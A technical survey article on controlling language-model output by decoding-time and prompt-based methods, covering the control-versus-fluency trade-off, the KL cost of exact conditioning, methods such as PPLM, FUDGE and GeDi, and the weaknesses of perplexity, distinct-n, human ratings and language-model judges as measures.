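# Decoding-time and prompt-based control of language models: the trade-off between attribute control and fluency

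## Controlling a language model's text: basic terms and the cost of perfect control

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to write text with a chosen property without making the text worse in other ways. The property, or *attribute*, may be a topic, a sentiment, a literary style or the absence of toxic language. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* that the text must have the chosen attribute and also stay fluent, helpful and varied.

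In practice, the two demands conflict. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), which studies models that generate text by diffusion, summarizes earlier findings that stronger control of sentiment, keywords or style often makes text less natural, with repetition or a drift in meaning. Researchers usually call this a trade-off between control and fluency. For most attributes, however, control requires only a small loss of fluency, and larger losses usually have other causes.

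### How a language model writes

A language model works with *tokens*: words, or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries. For any sequence of tokens the model computes how probable each vocabulary entry is to come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This is *sampling*. The probability of a whole text x, made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

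p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*, and passes it to the layer above. The model uses the top layer's hidden state to compute a score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding log 2 to a token's logit therefore doubles its probability relative to every other token's, and several control methods do little more than add to logits in this way.

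Tokens influence one another through attention. In each layer, the model derives two vectors from every token's hidden state, a *key* and a *value*. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens and combines their values, weighting each by how well its key matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so programs store them in a cache instead of recomputing them. The earlier text affects later tokens only through this cache, so altering the cache changes the effective context without changing the words.

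There are several ways to pick a token from the distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes greedy search, which always takes the most probable token and tends to produce repetitive text. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p. A temperature setting makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter.

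A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in ordinary text. Developers turn it into an *instruction-tuned model* by training it further on requests paired with suitable responses. Much of the early work on control used base models, especially GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most people who use language models today use instruction-tuned ones.

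### Two families of methods

Suppose the task is to continue the words "The painting" in a positive tone. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 this opening, among others, in *Plug and Play Language Models*, an early experiment on control. Without control, a base model might describe a theft, an auction or a disappointing exhibition.

Decoding-time control acts while the model is generating text, without changing its weights. Some methods use a *discriminator*, a model that estimates how likely a finished or unfinished text is to have the desired attribute. After "The painting was", a discriminator for positive tone would raise the probability of "magnificent" and lower that of "stolen". Other methods use a classifier's gradient to adjust the model's hidden states, or add a *steering vector*, a direction computed in advance, to those states. All of these methods have a *control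 strength*, a number that sets how strongly they steer the text toward the attribute.

Prompt-based control changes the model's input and leaves the generating procedure the same. The input may be a *control code*, a label that preceded texts of a certain kind during training, so the model generates that kind of text when given the label. It may also be a *learned prompt*, a set of vectors tuned by gradient descent that the model processes as if they were earlier context. For an instruction-tuned model, it can be an instruction to write a positive continuation.

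### The target distribution

Both families aim at the same thing, and writing it down makes them comparable. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model continues the opening text with x. Let p(a|x) be the probability that x has the attribute a; for a tone, this could be the share of readers who would call x positive. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of x among texts that have the attribute:

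p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

Here p(a) is the overall rate at which the base model's texts have the attribute. It is the same for every x, so

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

This is the *target distribution*. The factor p(x) keeps the text close to what the base model would write, and p(a|x) favours texts with the attribute.

Methods that work token by token need the same rule for an unfinished text. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write it as

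p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · p(a | x₁…xᵢ)

The base model provides the first factor on the right. The second factor is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, given only its beginning, and this is hard to obtain.

Decoding-time methods take p(x) from the base model, estimate p(a|x) separately and combine the two. They typically go wrong when the estimate is bad or the way of combining is crude. Steering vectors fit this description loosely, since they never compute p(a|x). Instead, the vector substitutes for the change that multiplying by p(a|x) would make.

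Prompt-based methods model p(x|a) directly, using a model that has learned to write differently when the signal is present. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains what the signal adds, using the example of a training corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer from the context which source it is continuing, so its next-token distribution is an average over the two, weighted by how much the text so far resembles each. A few Reddit-like sentences will make it write like Reddit. A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to infer it and can predict the next token for that source directly.

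In this family of methods, the signal may produce a distribution that differs from the target. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) measured such a gap in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. They wanted 30-token texts containing the string "amazing" from the base model Gemma-2B, and compared texts the model wrote when prompted to include the word with texts that contained it by chance. They discarded every text without the word, so both sets fully met the condition. The prompted texts put the word near the beginning far more often. They also resembled one another more, with a score of 0.438 on a standard measure of shared two-word sequences, against 0.315 for the chance texts.

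### What exact conditioning costs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a model's output must move from its ordinary distribution to have the attribute every time. For a distribution q and the base distribution p, it is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over texts x drawn from q. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is bits.

Take an attribute that a text either has or lacks. Then p(a|x) is 1 or 0, and the target distribution is easy to describe: texts without the attribute get probability zero, and every other text gets p(x)/p(a). The ratio of target to base probability is 1/p(a) for each text that remains, so the average of its logarithm is

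KL = −log p(a)

For an attribute found in one text in eight, perfect control makes the output diverge from the base model by log₂ 8, or 3 bits, over the whole text. For a 20-token text, that is 0.15 bit per token. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model and is commonly used as a proxy for fluency. The base model's perplexity on these texts would be only about 11 per cent higher than that of a model given the attribute in advance.

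Kim and colleagues show that of all distributions confined to texts with the attribute, the target has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, so no method that meets the condition every time can diverge less. If the attribute is a matter of degree, with p(a|x) between 0 and 1, the divergence of p(x|a) from p(x) is at most −log p(a), which is the exact value for an all-or-nothing attribute.

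The remaining texts also keep their relative probabilities, so a text that was twice as probable as another before conditioning still is afterwards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) concludes that conditioning of this kind causes no degeneration. Any increase in the share of garbled texts is bounded. If the base model garbles one text in a hundred, conditioning on an attribute that one text in eight has can raise that share to at most eight in a hundred, even if every garbled text has the attribute. If garbling is unrelated to the attribute, the share stays at one in a hundred.

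*Rejection sampling* is a simple procedure that reaches the target exactly. The base model writes drafts until one has the attribute, and the rest are discarded. This takes 1/p(a) drafts on average, or about eight in the example. Real rates for GPT-2 are similar. In experiments by Dathathri and colleagues, human judges found that 11.1 per cent of its unsteered texts were on a given topic and 19.3 per cent had a given strong sentiment, which would mean about nine and five drafts respectively.

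The same experiments nearly test the argument directly, because one variant writes several ordinary drafts and keeps the one its classifier scores highest. On sentiment, this selection raised the success rate from 19.3 to 41.5 per cent, and human ratings of fluency went from 3.54 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Steering the hidden states with the classifier's gradient, one draft at a time, had a similar success rate of 39.6 per cent, but fluency fell to 2.79. The comparison somewhat favours selection, because that procedure also discarded repetitive drafts. Still, GPT-2 could evidently write in the wanted tone without becoming less readable. Selection worked much less well on topics, with 15.8 per cent of texts on topic, against 46.9 per cent with the gradient. However, the topic scorer was only a list of words, and picking the best of a few drafts is a weaker procedure than generating drafts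 until one passes.

If exact conditioning reduces fluency this little, a large loss of fluency needs another explanation. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that apply here. A method can approximate the target distribution poorly, or it can be designed to approximate a different distribution.

A program can easily miss the target even if it checks each step perfectly. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A program that only forbids tokens that would immediately break the rule can let the model write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which has no sensible continuation. Rejection sampling on whole texts would have discarded that draft.

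### Control strength as an exponent

The other way of going wrong is deliberate. Users who find the attribute too faint can raise the second factor to a power ω:

p(x) · p(a|x)^ω

This is the base model when ω = 0 and the target distribution when ω = 1. Larger values favour texts that more certainly have the attribute. If the attribute is strictly yes-or-no and the check is perfect, p(a|x) is always 0 or 1, so every positive ω gives the same distribution. In practice, the choice of ω nearly always matters, because p(a|x) is a matter of degree or an estimate.

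As an invented example of this effect, suppose the base model could continue "The painting" in only four ways, and a classifier gives each a probability of being positive. The last four columns show how often each continuation would appear at a given ω.

| Continuation | p(x) | p(a\|x) | ω = 1 | ω = 5 | ω = 30 | ω = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was sold at auction in May | 0.600 | 0.30 | 65.0% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
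| was dull and badly hung | 0.299 | 0.02 | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| was a joy to stand before | 0.100 | 0.90 | 32.5% | 96.0% | 81.4% | 0.3% |
| wonderful superb wonderful superb | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 99.7% |

The table shows why people raise ω. By the classifier's figures, 28 per cent of the base model's output is positive. At ω = 1 this rises to only 49 per cent, because the lukewarm auction sentence is so common. At ω = 5 it is 89 per cent, and the gibberish is still rare. Raising ω to 30 adds another three points but makes the gibberish more than ten times as frequent, and at ω = 100 almost all the output is gibberish. The base model gives the gibberish string a very low probability, but a large enough exponent lets a tiny advantage in the classifier's score outweigh any difference in p(x).

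Published values of ω are often well above 1. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) guided GPT-2 with a smaller model. They used ω = 30 in most of their experiments and reported text about as good as the unguided model's. Their 30 is not equivalent to the 30 in the table, because they applied the exponent at every token and to probabilities they had first softened according to the length of the text. Yang and Klein note that their method would allow the same adjustment, but they left it out because it departs from Bayes' rule.

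The exponent also has a counterpart in training. Developers often fine-tune a model to produce text with a high reward r(x), while a penalty weighted by a coefficient β keeps the model close to the original. Korbak and colleagues show that the best solution is proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is log p(a|x), this is the formula above with ω = 1/β. Without the penalty, the best solution is a model that produces only the highest-scoring text, or several texts if they tie. In experiments near this extreme, fluency and variety fall.

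*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) reports on adding the short-phrase statistics of a style, such as that of *Don Quixote*, to a model's logits with strength λ. The base model's perplexity on the resulting text was 43.4 without steering, 21.1 at λ = 0.1, and more than 1,500 at λ = 0.8. The increase from no steering to λ = 0.8 is more than five bits per token, whereas the one-in-eight attribute in the earlier calculation adds three bits for an entire text.

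### Where the argument gives out

Rare attributes are difficult mainly because of the computing they need. The KL divergence from the original model grows with the logarithm of 1/p(a), while the number of drafts grows with 1/p(a). In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "amazing" appeared in one of every 435 unprompted texts. Conditioning on it gives a divergence of less than 9 bits, or about 0.3 bit per token, but takes an average of 435 drafts for each accepted text. A strongly positive ending to a story with a negative opening appeared once in 200 drafts.

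Several groups have reduced the number of rejected drafts. Kim and colleagues first trained a second model to approximate the target and then applied rejection sampling to its output. This raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416 for "amazing" and from 0.005 to 0.306 for the endings, but the results depart slightly from the exact target. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the target exact. Its method records every beginning that it finds cannot lead to a valid text and removes that beginning's probability from later draws. On a task of generating test inputs for software, an older adaptive method still rejected more than 99 per cent of drafts after 1,000 samples, while this one rejected between 70 and 95 per cent after 100. The gain depends on being able to tell from an unfinished text that it has already broken the rule, which is possible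 when the rule is a grammar but not when it is a positive tone.

Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient token-by-token generator has exactly the target distribution for some models and easily checked conditions. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that token-by-token generation would be exact if the program had the true chance of success from every unfinished text, but this chance is typically intractable to compute, and learned estimates of it contain errors.

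When attributes are rarer still, fluency may suffer too. The bound on garbled text is the base model's rate of garbling divided by p(a), so it exceeds 1 and sets no limit when p(a) is smaller than that rate. Yang and Klein used GPT-2 to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. Unaided, it failed on all 154. Their guided version succeeded on 44 per cent, but perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9 and an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Some of that loss is probably due to the attribute itself.

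Imperfect classifiers are a more common problem. Suppose a filter recognises 95 per cent of texts with an attribute that occurs in one text in eight, and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest. About 27 per cent of the texts it accepts will lack the attribute. If the attribute occurs in one text in a hundred, the same filter passes about five wrong texts for every right one. With rejection sampling, these errors weaken control but have little effect on fluency, because the base model wrote every accepted text unaided. They do more harm when a method optimises text to raise the classifier's score. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked gradient steering soon produces unnatural texts that fool the classifier, and they added two corrections to bring the output closer to what the base model would write.

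Finally, the target distribution is a standard of faithfulness to the base model, so it inherits that model's faults. Judges rated unsteered GPT-2 about 3.6 out of 5 for fluency, so perfect conditioning on an attribute unrelated to fluency would also score about 3.6. A method that starts from a different p(x) can score higher. An instruction-tuned model, for example, has a different distribution from its base model, and its text can be more fluent than text sampled from the base model's target distribution.

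## How attribute control and fluency are measured

A program can easily check whether a text contains the word "amazing", but no program can settle whether a text is positive, on topic or fluent. Researchers estimate these properties with classifiers, word counts, the probabilities of a second language model, human ratings and, increasingly, ratings from a language model. All of these measures have known weaknesses, and the choice of measure can change which control method looks better.

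### Attribute accuracy

Attribute accuracy is the share of generated texts that a classifier labels as having the attribute. Some studies report the classifier's average probability instead. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports this average for sentiment and toxicity. For topics, it reports how many words in each text came from a topic list.

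A two-way classifier must label every text positive or negative, even a neutral one. This probably explains the gap between classifier and human results in the sentiment experiments of Dathathri and colleagues. Their external classifier found the wanted sentiment in 52.2 per cent of unsteered GPT-2's texts, about chance level, while human judges found it in 19.3 per cent. For GPT-2 fine-tuned to be positive, the figures were 77.8 and 13.3 per cent. The judges compared texts in pairs, so their figures depend partly on the competing text.

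Attribute measures also tend not to penalize bad writing. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used several methods to make language models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots and socks. One of their measures converts the text and the concept's name into vectors and computes their similarity. A sensible passage about carrots and vitamin A scored 0.542, while a text that repeated "Carrots are carrot" over and over scored 0.600. Ranking the methods by their average score on this measure gave almost the same order as a language-model judge did, but the judge was also instructed to disregard grammar and coherence.

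An attribute score is hard to interpret without a measure of text quality. In tests by Castillo and colleagues, one simple steering vector came close to their own model's attribute scores only at strengths where text quality collapsed.

### Circular evaluation

The problem gets worse when the same classifier guides generation and scores the output. Every classifier gives some texts scores that are too high, and a method that searches for high scores will find those texts. In the hypothetical painting example, nearly all the output at ω = 100 is gibberish, but control is almost perfect according to the classifier's scores.

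A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same reviews are likely to learn the same accidental cues, such as the name of an actor who appears in well-liked films, and both will then misclassify text that relies on those cues. Dathathri and colleagues trained their guiding and scoring classifiers on different datasets, but both consisted of film reviews, so some cues may have carried over. Gu and colleagues scored four methods with a classifier trained on the IMDB film reviews, and one of those methods, GeDi, was trained on the same reviews. If this overlap raised GeDi's score, it did not raise it enough to put GeDi ahead. GeDi's best setting reached 55 per cent positivity, against 65 per cent for DExperts, which steers with two small models trained on other data.

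PPLM, the gradient method of Dathathri and colleagues, and FUDGE, Yang and Klein's discriminator method, both steered text with a list of topic words. The topic measure was circular because it counted words from that same list. The military list also includes "company", "tank" and "win", which have common civilian uses. At its best setting PPLM produced 3.06 list words per text and FUDGE 1.82, yet human raters scored FUDGE higher for being on topic, at 49.6 per cent against 41.0 for PPLM. This comparison is rough because the raters scored the two methods in separate batches.

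One problem with language-model judges is that, in research on steering, a single frontier model often both generates the outputs and evaluates them, as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, separated the roles, using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training examples and GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the most common automatic measure of fluency. A scoring model q computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

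PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁))

Researchers usually choose a scoring model that did not generate the text, because control can change the generating model's probabilities in unknown ways.

Suppose "The painting was" continues with "a joy to behold", and the scoring model gives these four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.1. The product of the probabilities is 0.0001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10. It would be the same if each word had been one of ten equally likely options.

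If the text repeats the phrase twice more, and each repeated word has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of all 12 words is 2.3. If the phrase is instead "a joy to smell", and "smell" has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity of the four words is about 32. Lower perplexity counts as better, so the repetitive text scores best and the unusual phrase scores worst.

Real models show the same pattern. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. They also compared human text with continuations by GPT-2, using GPT-2 itself as the scoring model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Text produced by greedy search had a perplexity of 1.50, and 74 per cent of these texts ended in a loop. Text sampled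 from the full distribution had a perplexity of 22.73 and was often incoherent. On these figures, good text has a perplexity between these extremes, and Holtzman and colleagues recommend aiming for the perplexity of human writing instead of the lowest possible value. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so ordinary prose repeatedly uses words to which a model assigns low probability.

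This matters for controlled text because strong steering often produces loops. When Macocco and colleagues steered the model SmolLM3-3B towards carrots, it repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". The "Carrots are carrot" text had a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31. The question's score is high partly because it is short, and the first tokens of a text are hard to predict from so little context. Original wording also raises perplexity. When asked to describe a sound, a model fine-tuned on texts about socks wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Macocco and colleagues give this sentence as an example of fluent writing that gets a poor perplexity score.

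They then averaged the scores for each of 48 combinations of model and method, and compared perplexity with a language-model judge's fluency ratings. The rank correlation was 0. If perplexity were a reliable measure of fluency, the correlation would have been close to −1, because the most fluent combinations would have had the lowest perplexity.

The result combines very different cases, including repetitive loops that lower perplexity and elaborate prose that raises it, so perplexity may still be useful within a single method. For instance, the perplexity above 1,500 for strong n-gram steering clearly indicates broken text. But perplexity can also fail within a method. In the sentiment experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, human fluency ratings fell while perplexity stayed the same.

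Perplexity can also hide serious errors because it averages over tokens. In a 100-token text, replacing one sensible word with an absurd one that is 100,000 times less probable increases perplexity by only 12 per cent. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a stronger result for a wide class of transformers. If such a model can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence of bits, there are other long sequences that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. The proof changes one bit in a long string. The model's predictions barely change, so it gets that bit wrong, but one error has little effect on the average over a long string. They also trained a model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Across versions of the model, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94 on strings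 as short as those in training, but positive on much longer strings. These results concern correct answers and not fluency, but perplexity involves the same averaging when it is used to measure fluency.

Perplexity also depends on how many of the most probable tokens the model samples from. Gu and colleagues measured GPT-2 without any control and got a perplexity of 21.8 when sampling from the top 10 tokens, 45.6 with the top 100 and 58.0 with the top 200. They ran PPLM with the top 10 and FUDGE with the top 200. PPLM's average perplexity was 40.7, which is 87 per cent above uncontrolled GPT-2 at the same setting. FUDGE's was higher, at 64.3, but only 11 per cent above uncontrolled GPT-2 at its setting.

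### Counting repeated words

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text or set of texts, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For single words in a single text, it is the *type-token ratio*. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Repeating the sentence ten times lowers the ratio to 0.06. The sock sentence has 12 different words out of 13, a ratio of 0.92.

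In the comparison by Macocco and colleagues, the type-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency, the best of their measures that need little compute. It probably did well mainly because the steering methods they tested mostly failed by repeating the concept. They doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for methods that do subtler damage. Shuffling the words of a text leaves the ratio unchanged, and a list of random words would score close to 1. They also suggest that training a control method to maximise the ratio might improve the method, but the ratio could then no longer serve as an independent check on it.

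Distinct-n scores tend to fall as the amount of text grows, since common words such as "the" recur in any long passage. Dathathri and colleagues computed distinct-n across all the texts for an attribute, which can also reveal whether a method writes similar texts each time. But CTRL, a model trained with control codes, had fewer samples in their topic comparison, which raised its scores.

### Human ratings and language-model judges

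Human raters can recognise both repetitive loops and original sentences, but they often disagree about fluency. Researchers usually report agreement as *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Gu and colleagues employed three raters, whose kappas were 0.56 to 0.85 for the attribute but only 0.30 to 0.41 for fluency on a five-point scale.

Human fluency ratings also depend on which methods are being compared. When Dathathri and colleagues compared the combination of gradient steering and selection with several other methods in sentiment experiments, its average fluency ranged from 3.29 to 3.75 out of 5 depending on the comparison, although one comparison covered only positive texts. A difference of a few tenths between two studies is therefore weak evidence of a difference in fluency. Human ratings of single texts also miss a lack of variety, as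 Holtzman and colleagues note, because a rater cannot see that a method repeats the same good sentence across texts.

Language-model judges cost less than human raters. Macocco and colleagues had OLMo2-32B-IT score each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, and separately for the concept and for following the instruction. To check the judge, they scored about 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. Their fluency scores matched the judge's on 1,004 texts and differed by two points on only 15. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.62 for fluency, because chance agreement is high when one score is much more common than the others. Kappa was 0.78 for the concept and 0.46 for following instructions. When models asked to "explain a belief" merely defined the word "belief", the judge tended to give 2 for following the instruction where the humans gave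 1.

The human raters had an average kappa of 0.82 with one another across all three measures, on 30 texts that they all scored. That is far above the agreement in Gu and colleagues' study, perhaps because raters have less to disagree about on a three-point scale and this kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *MetaSteer* reports agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and one human annotator on a related scale, but for only 50 texts.

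A judge of this kind can reliably detect broken text. Finer differences are harder to detect, since most instruction-tuned models in Macocco and colleagues' study already averaged close to the maximum fluency score of 2.

### Comparing methods over a range of strengths

Nearly every decoding-time method can trade fluency for control by changing its control strength. A comparison at one setting each may therefore reflect the settings more than the methods. The results of Gu and colleagues for legal topics show how much this matters:

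| Legal topics | PPLM: topic words | PPLM: perplexity | FUDGE: topic words | FUDGE: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all strengths | 1.13 | 55.0 | 1.57 | 52.7 |
| Best single strength | 3.35 | 60.3 | 3.06 | 63.4 |

Averaged over all strengths, FUDGE has more topic words and lower perplexity. With each method at its best setting, PPLM leads on both.

Combining the measures into one score can hide which of them is low. Yang and colleagues use the harmonic mean of three judge ratings, for the attribute, relevance to the instruction and fluency. A text rated 2, 2 and 1 in that order scores 1.5, and so does a text rated 1, 2 and 2, although the first has strong control and awkward language and the second has weak control and fluent language. They also use this score to choose one strength per method for some of their tests, and acknowledge that choosing it on the evaluation prompts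 may make the results somewhat optimistic.

Plotting fluency against control for many strengths avoids having to choose one. Gu and colleagues made an early attempt to reduce such a curve to one number, in a paper that also introduced a way to vary the strength from token to token. They raised the strength in steps, stopped before the text broke down, and fitted a straight line to perplexity as a function of control. The slope of the line is the increase in perplexity per unit of control. For positive sentiment, the slope was 137 for PPLM, so a gain of ten percentage points in positivity raised perplexity by about 14 points. The slope for DExperts was 64.5, about half as much.

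The slope does not measure the height of the curve. On legal topics, PPLM has a slope of 3.3 and FUDGE one of 11.8, even though FUDGE has the better averages. The slope also depends on the test conditions. DExperts had a lower slope than FUDGE with two gloomy opening texts, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", but a higher one with 15 mostly neutral openings and the same sampling rule for every method. Because the fit covers only the range before the text breaks down, the slope cannot measure *attribute collapse*, the sudden loss of fluency when control strength passes a critical value.

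Recent studies more often show how control and fluency change across a range of steering strengths. Castillo and colleagues tested 12 strengths per method, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) plots classifier confidence and judged fluency over a range of strengths for seven attribute conditions. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) compares *Pareto frontiers*, which keep only the settings that no other setting beats on both control and fluency. These comparisons still depend on how control and fluency are measured. For sentiment steering, that paper scored fluency by the text's likelihood under the same model that wrote it, a measure on which GPT-2's repetitive loops scored better than human prose.

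## Changing hidden states with a classifier's gradient

PPLM, the gradient method of Dathathri and colleagues, changes a model's hidden states, the numbers the model has computed from a text, without changing the text itself. A *gradient* shows how a score would respond to a small change in each of the numbers used to compute it. PPLM uses gradients to adjust hidden states during generation, whereas developers normally use them to adjust a model's weights during training.

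### How PPLM picks a token

Suppose GPT-2 has written "The painting was" and should continue in a positive tone. PPLM edits H, the cache of keys and values that is the model's only access to the earlier text.

The program first runs the model forward and computes a score for the attribute, log p(a|x). It then works backward through the same computation to find how the score depends on each number in H, and moves H a short way in the direction that raises the score:

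ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here ΔH is the edit, which starts at zero, g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is its length. The step size α is the control strength, and γ sets how much the method evens out strong and weak gradients. After 3 to 10 such steps, the program runs the model forward with the edited cache and samples one token from the new distribution. It repeats this for each token.

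The attribute score can come from a word list. In that case the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the next token is on the list:

log p(a|x) = log Σ p(wᵢ)

Steering with a word list needs no training. Editing the hidden states also raises the probability of related words that are not on the list. In one text steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". A baseline that directly multiplies the probabilities of listed words can't have this effect.

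For sentiment, where a word list would be crude, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on labelled sentences from film reviews. Its input is the average of the model's top-layer hidden states, and it has only about 1,000 parameters per attribute. The classifier has to score the text including the next token, which the program has not yet chosen. PPLM therefore feeds the model a probability-weighted average of all the candidate tokens' *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

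The sentiment experiments used γ = 1, which makes every step within a layer equally long, however weak the gradient. A text that is already plainly positive is therefore pushed as hard as a neutral one. With exact conditioning, by contrast, multiplying by p(a|x) changes almost nothing once nearly every likely continuation is positive. The problem is more obvious with word lists, since a text about science needs a few scientific words, not one at every position. For word lists, the program divides the gradient by the largest one seen so far, which makes the steps smaller where a listed word would be unlikely anyway. It also edits only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, because this gave more fluent text.

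### Keeping the text fluent

PPLM has three protections against bad text. One is a penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the KL divergence between the edited and original next-token distributions. Each gradient step reduces this divergence while raising the attribute score.

That is a very low weight. In Korbak and colleagues' formula, ω is 1 divided by the penalty's weight, so this weight corresponds to ω = 100, where the invented painting example gave almost nothing but gibberish. The correspondence is loose, because PPLM optimises one token at a time, but it suggests that the penalty alone would not keep the text fluent. It probably matters more that PPLM takes only a few small steps and stops far short of the optimum.

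The next protection, *geometric-mean fusion*, mixes the edited distribution p̃ with the original p before sampling:

p_final(x) ∝ p̃(x)^s · p(x)^(1−s)

Dathathri and colleagues set s between 0.8 and 0.95, so fusion also has only a mild effect. Suppose the edit raises a token's probability from one in a million to one half. With s = 0.9, fusion makes that token only about 3.7 times less likely relative to a token whose probability the edit left unchanged. Sampling from the ten most probable tokens, as all their experiments did, does not exclude such a token, because the edit has already put it among the ten.

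Finally, the program generates ten drafts, discards the repetitive ones and ranks the rest by attribute score. It measures repetition by averaging distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3. The experimenters kept the best three drafts for topics and the best one for sentiment.

### What the edits gained and lost on GPT-2

Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient edits and the ranking separately on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Human judges rated the text for the attribute and scored its fluency out of 5.

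| | On topic | Fluency | Perplexity | Right sentiment | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradient edits only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Edits and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

For topic control, the edits quadrupled the success rate and lowered fluency by about 0.2 points, though the loss varied by topic. For religion, the share of on-topic texts rose from 5 to 57 per cent and fluency fell from 3.66 to 3.20. For military topics, the share rose only from 4 to 19 per cent, and fluency did not fall.

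On sentiment, the edits damaged fluency much more, and perplexity did not reflect this at all. Judges rated only 3.7 per cent of unmodified GPT-2's texts as strongly positive, and the edits raised this to 41.5 per cent. But 34.8 per cent of its texts were already negative, and the edits raised this only to 37.8 per cent, while fluency fell from 3.67 to 2.84. Judges compared the texts in pairs, so clumsy wording may have made some negative texts less convincing. Even so, when the model could easily produce the attribute unaided, a single edited draft gained too little control to justify the loss of fluency.

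Ranking recovered much of the lost fluency, raising the score from 2.79 to 3.29, and almost doubled the success rate. The edited texts vary widely in quality, and drawing ten lets the program discard the worst. The best results in the table therefore required ten edited drafts for each text.

The sentiment runs took ten steps of size 0.03 per token and edited the whole cache. The topic runs took three steps of size 0.01 and edited only the last five tokens. The step sizes are hard to compare because the runs used different normalisation, but the heavier editing is a likely reason for the greater damage in the sentiment runs.

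### Why the edits damage the text

In training, a language model only processes caches produced by real sequences of tokens, but a gradient step can move the cache anywhere. Some directions that raise the classifier's score correspond to more positive text, but many others correspond to no text at all. Both the model and the classifier behave unpredictably there, since the classifier was also trained on hidden states from real sentences. Researchers call inputs that exploit such gaps *adversarial examples*. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, saw this effect when they optimised the embeddings of a text instead of its cache. When they let the embeddings move freely, most of the solutions with good scores were garbled.

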